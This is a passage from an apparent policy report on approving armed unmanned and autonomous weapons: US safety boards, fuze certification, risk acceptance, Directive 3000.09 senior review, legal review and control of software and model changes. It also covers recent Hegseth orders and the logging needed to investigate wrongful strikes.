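Good testing of the preset version could therefore support a believable claim about accidental errors over an empty desert, as long as someone keeps checking that the desert is empty. Over a town, testers would have to sample far more kinds of vehicles and surroundings against a much stricter limit, and they probably could never finish. A decoy that fools the weapon in the desert wastes the attacker's warhead, but a decoy beside an apartment block could lead the weapon to kill the people inside.

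## Approving the system and controlling later changes

Once testing ends, somebody has to decide whether an armed unmanned system's remaining risk is acceptable. In the United States, several groups share this decision. Safety boards review the weapon, acquisition officials accept its remaining risks, and lawyers check that it is lawful. Some autonomous weapons also need two rounds of approval from three senior officials.

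If the US Army bought the preset version of the example aircraft, which selects its own targets, the approvals would come in roughly this order:

| When | Who has to agree | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Three senior officials | Design, test plans, preliminary legal review |
| Before crews handle live warheads | Officials who may accept the risk, advised by safety boards | Hazard analyses, early fuze tests |
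| Before initial production | Army fuze board | Fuze design and test results |
| Before fielding | Safety boards, lawyers, risk acceptors and three senior officials | Full safety data package, test results, final legal review, proof of training |

The approval version, in which the operator approves each strike, would not need the senior officials.

### The safety boards

The Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon Systems Safety Review Board each review whole weapons. There is also a joint review process, and the Department of Defense lists a working group where the services' weapon safety specialists meet.

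A programme sends its board a safety data package, which usually contains a description of the weapon and its use, the hazard analyses, fault trees, test reports, software evidence and a list of the remaining risks. For the example aircraft, the package should include the clean run after the correction and also the earlier bench test in which a restarted computer performed an old fire command, so that the board can see which kind of fault the first proof missed.

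The Army has a separate board for fuzes. *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, a 2011 briefing by Janow, then the board's chairman, describes three certificates. An optional initial certificate supports testing. An interim certificate is mandatory before initial production, and a final one is mandatory before materiel release, when the Army allows the weapon to be issued to troops.

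Each certificate covers one fuze configuration in one application. Janow complains that some contractors and defence staff had implied to customers that a certified fuze would automatically be certified for a different weapon. Certification for a missile is little evidence that a fuze would qualify for an aircraft that takes off gently and returns with its warhead.

The fuze board can't veto a weapon. In Janow's flow chart, if the board isn't satisfied, the milestone decision authority (the official who decides whether a programme moves to its next stage) can still go ahead without a certificate. Somebody has to be able to overrule the board because fuze engineers can't judge how badly troops need a weapon, though this seems inconsistent with the word "mandatory". An official who overrules the board should have to sign for the decision and attach the board's objections.

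### Who accepts the remaining risk

Under the department's acquisition rules, larger risks need approval from more senior officials. A programme manager may accept low and medium risks. Serious risks go to the programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, and high risks to the service's top acquisition official. A representative of the troops who will use the weapon must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. The responsible official must accept a risk before anyone, including test crews, is exposed to the hazard.

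If a programme skips the work that MIL-STD-882E requires for its identification software, the software's criticality index determines who must sign to accept the risk. At index 1 the top official must accept it, but at index 3 the programme manager, who also answers for cost and schedule, could accept it alone. Reviewers should therefore check the index before the signature.

Departures from the 2021 safety guide must also be accepted. The Department of Defense uses "should" throughout the guide's precepts, so a reviewer can't fail a design only because it doesn't follow one. To make a precept binding on the manufacturer, a buyer has to write it into the contract using "shall".

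A useful deviation record lists the precept not followed, the engineering reason, the hazard, whatever replaces the missing protection, the resulting risk, the person who accepted that risk and the version of the aircraft covered. Without a version number, a deviation accepted for a desert trial can still be treated as valid when the aircraft is used in combat above farmland. The preset version needs one record for arm and fire messages that both originate aboard, and another for attacking newly found trucks while out of contact.

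### The senior review

The January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 sets out the senior review. The Department of War's official policy index, *DoW Issuances*, still listed that text in August 2026.

In that text, DoD requires the review for autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system before formal development. The same officials must approve it again before fielding, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment takes the place of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so an aircraft that troops use in war needs the second review even if it is called a prototype.

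Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only objects.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed unmanned vehicles or vessels, and engage only objects.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

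The third exemption is the loosest. In 2023, Breaking Defense quoted Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, warning that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. An enemy tank usually has people inside, even though it is an object.

The approval version of the example aircraft falls under the first exemption, as long as it has no preset mode that anyone intends to use. A manufacturer could leave that mode in the software and declare that nobody intends to switch it on. DoD's rules call for programmes to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Because a declared intention can change quickly, the document should include what stops a unit from enabling the mode.

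Before development, the three officials verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need test results that cover realistic conditions and enemy action, and a demonstration that the displays, training and tactics let people exercise judgment. The programme must also have a monitoring scheme in place to catch later changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

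In an urgent military need, the Vice Chairman or any of the under secretaries involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review. The waiver covers only the review and its criteria, so the weapon must still be tested and undergo a separate legal review. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers, so it would be prudent for the Deputy Secretary to set one when granting them.

It isn't publicly known whether the review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Campaigners asked again in January 2023 and were told only that the department couldn't comment on specific weapons. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the US military doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but the department hasn't said so directly.

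### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. US policy separately requires a similar review, in which lawyers check the weapon against all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

The review covers the weapon and its intended use, but it can't determine in advance whether each strike will be lawful. For the preset version, lawyers would need the false-target rate for each excluded class and the conditions in which testers measured it. A finding that the aircraft is lawful "against military radars in open desert" would be far more useful than a finding that it is lawful when used properly, because the second is true of almost any weapon.

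Britain has joined the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the review in stages as a purchase advances, and the ministry doesn't normally publish the results. Britain appears to have no separate senior review for autonomous weapons.

In Britain, named commanders known as duty holders answer personally for risks to life in the activities they run. The American system leaves the decision to accept risk mainly to the officials who buy the weapon and asks the users to agree. An advantage of the British system is that the person who accepts the risk of an armed aircraft returning to base also commands the people on the landing field. The system is better suited to that risk than to the risk of a mistaken strike, because duty holders deal mainly with accidents.

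### Thirty days to arm a small drone

On 10 July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered weapons boards to respond faster to requests to arm small drones. His order, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), gives the boards 30 days to respond. The deadline applies to drones in Groups 1 and 2, which weigh up to about 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and might cover the example aircraft.

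Hegseth argued for speed on the grounds that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that adversaries collectively build millions of them a year, and that US units lacked the small armed drones they needed. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote. A slow board does get troops killed if they go without a weapon that would have protected them, and soldiers who can't get an approved munition may improvise a worse one.

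The order requires a board to respond, but the board can refuse the request or name the missing tests. Even responding on time could be difficult, because Janow's flow chart shows the Army fuze board holding only quarterly reviews. If requests arrived at random and had to wait for the next meeting, they would wait about 45 days on average, and two in three would miss the deadline before anyone discussed them. The boards therefore need extra meetings or reviews by correspondence, and enough experts to staff them.

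A month is probably enough to decide whether a well-known fuze suits a slightly different aircraft if the tests are already done, but it is unlikely to be enough for a new fuze that still needs drop, vibration and temperature tests. Programmes should be able to ask the board about a design long before they make the formal request.

Hegseth's order also told the services to exempt small drones, with few exceptions, from airworthiness and materiel release requirements, and this may matter more than the deadline. The Army's final fuze certificate is due just before materiel release. Ostar-Exel and Picinic still described the fuze safety standards as mandatory in August 2026, so the requirement remains, but there may no longer be a materiel release at which to enforce it. A programme office should require the certificate before some other event, such as the first delivery of live warheads.

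There appear to be no public figures on how many arming requests the boards have received or refused, or on how many approved drones later had accidents. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the deadline removed needless delay or useful scrutiny.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, US Senator Gallego (2026) raised a related concern about the rushed update of Directive 3000.09. Weaker reviews could lead to strikes on friendly forces or on civilians in a host country, which might then withdraw US access to bases and airspace. An adversary could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a good reason to require resistance to deception for approval rather than add it in a later upgrade.

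The department has gone further for weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of 5 November that tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. It is fair to record the risk of refusing a weapon, but the same form should also record the risk of approving it. Otherwise, reviewers will have failures recorded against them for refusing unsafe weapons but not for approving them.

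### One manager for unmanned systems

The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum by Hegseth dated 29 June, moved responsibility for many of these decisions to a single new manager for most unmanned programmes, apart from the existing major ones. The manager sets the safety certification standards, acts as milestone decision authority, decides when a system is ready for mass production and can halt the fielding of any system.

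A single manager could end contradictory demands from different services, and the power to halt fielding is a safeguard. The weakness is that, under the memorandum and Janow's flow chart combined, the official who writes the safety certification standards can also proceed without a certificate, and works under an instruction that "speed of execution is paramount". The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who also decides on waivers of the senior review. The memorandum doesn't identify who accepts high mishap risks, so a programme should get this confirmed in writing before it needs that person's signature.

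The planned Autonomous Warfare Command hasn't changed any of these responsibilities yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability. Officials planned to discuss its acquisition powers with Congress by the end of December 2026. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate whatever powers are available if Congress doesn't legislate.

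Those powers would matter for approval. Directive 3000.09 makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons for senior review. A new command that bought its own drones would need the same duties. Even without those duties, as a combatant command it could use autonomous weapons only as approved.

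### When a change reopens approval

Approval applies to the aircraft as reviewed. DoD requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon differs "substantially" in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it falls outside what officials approved. DoD doesn't define "substantially". The legal review requirement covers any intended modification, substantial or not.

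A workable rule is to reopen an approval only if the person who signed it would have needed different evidence to approve the changed aircraft.

| Change to the example aircraft | Evidence that no longer applies | Who looks again |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic added to the no-strike map | None, once someone has checked the map | Commander and operator |
| Security fix in the radio software | Tests of command checks and lost links | Software safety reviewers |
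| New recognition model, same targets | All identification results | Safety board, lawyers; senior reviewers for the preset version |
| Third radar vehicle added to the target list | Identification results for all classes, and the target profile | As above |
| Snow-covered mountains instead of desert | Identification, navigation and link tests | As above |
| Larger warhead | Fuze certificate, safe distance, expected civilian harm | Fuze and safety boards, lawyers |
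| Preset mode added to the approval version | Most of the safety case | Everyone, starting before development |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Changing one line of code could remove the two-hour limit, while a complete redesign of the map display might affect only the operator trials.

Changes that can only prevent attacks should go through a faster process. If an ally brings a new radar truck into an area and the aircraft labels it as hostile, planners should be able to exclude that area within minutes, without a board's approval. Reopening it to attacks needs more care.

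### A new recognition model

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the identification software with 5,000 new pictures. The update may need more than a quick check, even though the new model misses fewer radar trucks and the targets and search area stay the same.

Retraining a model can allow new attacks as well as prevent others. The retrained model may stop accepting buses as targets but start accepting weather stations, and nobody can detect this by inspecting its weights. The old model's clean record therefore doesn't apply to the new one, and the programme needs a new test at the full sample size.

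The fuze certificate should remain valid, provided that the fuze never depended on the model. The proof of the run-time monitor should also hold if engineers can show that the new model runs in its own memory and doesn't delay the monitor. This separation lets the programme concentrate its retesting on the part that changed.

For the approval version, the safety board should see the new error rates, and operators need to learn the new model's typical mistakes. An operator who learned to distrust the old model at dusk may now distrust the new one at the wrong time of day. For the preset version, the programme should also send the results to the senior reviewers' staff and ask whether the earlier approval still covers the aircraft. The manufacturer shouldn't make that judgment alone. A lower average error rate isn't enough to show that the approval still applies if errors on civilian radars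 have risen.

Hegseth's 2025 order calls for drone data to support "nightly model retraining", and for software updates within hours of an automated cybersecurity check and an expedited command authorisation. Repeated updates like these create another problem, because a cybersecurity check can show that nobody has tampered with the file, but not that the model recognises an ambulance.

Testers can rerun stored pictures overnight, which makes quick retesting possible. But a model exactly at the permitted error limit still passes one test in 20. If a manufacturer submits such a model every night, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes within 30 nights is

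1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Results from similar models on the same pictures would be less independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a manufacturer who keeps trying until a model passes would still be selecting partly for luck. Testers should record every attempt, regularly use new pictures, and require higher confidence when updates are frequent.

Fast updates can also prevent wrong strikes, which is why the senior reviewers must confirm that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly. If the current model strikes one wrong vehicle in every hundred searches and a force flies ten searches a day, about three wrong strikes will occur before a correction that takes 30 days arrives, and about nine if it takes 90 days. The commander can prevent all these strikes by withdrawing the aircraft or switching to a mode that needs the operator's approval, and should do so while testers check the correction.

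### Learning and changes in the field

Two precepts in the 2021 safety guide cover learning in the field: OSP-11 for operation and DSP-13 for design. The simplest safe arrangement is for the aircraft to record sensor data but never change its own recognition model. Engineers then train a new model on the ground, test it and release it under a version number. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, they would soon have 200 different recognition models that no board had reviewed.

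Field data also needs correct labels. If the aircraft strikes a weather station, logs it as "radar vehicle destroyed", and that entry goes into the next night's training, the software learns to make the same mistake with more confidence. An enemy could exploit this by parking convincing decoys where the aircraft will film them. Someone independent of the model has to confirm what each object was before it becomes a training example, and nightly retraining leaves little time for that.

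The 2025 order also encourages frontline troops to modify small drones within 24 hours and to swap payloads and software packages. Troops often notice a problem first, and a bracket that stops a camera from shaking may improve identification. But each of the fuze board's certificates covers only one configuration, so a soldier who fits a different warhead may unknowingly fly an uncertified weapon.

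Ostar-Exel and Picinic report that standards officials are discussing how to meet the demand for modular payloads that fit many platforms. One solution is to approve a family of combinations in advance, each with its own safe distance and software version. Units could then choose any combination on the list, and the aircraft would not arm with anything else aboard. Even a new camera bracket needs a quick check, because a different mounting angle could take the aircraft outside the conditions in which testers measured its errors.

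DoD also requires testing of changes made after the initial operational tests, to make sure they haven't degraded critical safety features. A change to how the system moves between states may require testing the whole system again. For the example aircraft, a new way to get from "returning" back to "armed" would be such a change, even if it took only ten lines of code.

### Records that can explain a wrong strike

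Suppose the aircraft destroys a civilian weather station. Investigators have to distinguish between several causes that would look the same from the crater.

| Possible cause | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Model mislabelled the station | Original picture and radio signal, model version, scores for all classes |
| Operator couldn't see enough to refuse | What the screen showed, and the time of each action |
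| Planners loaded an old boundary | Mission data, its version, and who verified it |
| Aircraft had strayed | Position from each sensor, with the estimated error |
| Old or misdirected command got through | Sender, weapon identifier, times of issue and arrival, result of each check |
| Unit had changed the aircraft | Log of parts, software and repairs |
| Warhead went off without a fire command | Fuze state and power throughout the flight |

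The records should also include the authority table in force, the approvals and deviations that applied, and the state of the link, because several causes may combine, as they did when a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado. With a log that recorded only "operator approved target", investigators would have looked only at the operator.

The clocks on the control station and the aircraft should agree, because a small error can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the station's clock is two seconds slow and logs an abort sent at 10:00:19 as 10:00:17. If the aircraft correctly logs the start of its dive at 10:00:18, the records will wrongly suggest that it dived after the operator sent the abort. Each record should therefore include the measured difference between the two clocks.

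A successful attack destroys the example aircraft, along with any log aboard. In the approval version, the control station still has the picture, the operator's actions and the commands. In the preset version, an attack without a link may leave no record of why the software chose its target. The programme could have a second aircraft nearby receive the log before the dive, or it could forbid attacks when no one can receive the evidence. If it does neither, whoever accepts the risk should know that some wrong strikes will be impossible to explain, so the same fault may recur.

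Flights that end with the warhead still aboard are a better source of evidence. Their logs can show every vehicle the software wrongly accepted as a target before an operator refused the strike, every rejected command and every fuze that returned partly armed. The logs also provide the totals needed to calculate incident rates. Senator Kelly's bill would create a repository for certifications and incidents, which would be most useful if it linked each incident to the version of the system that officials had approved.
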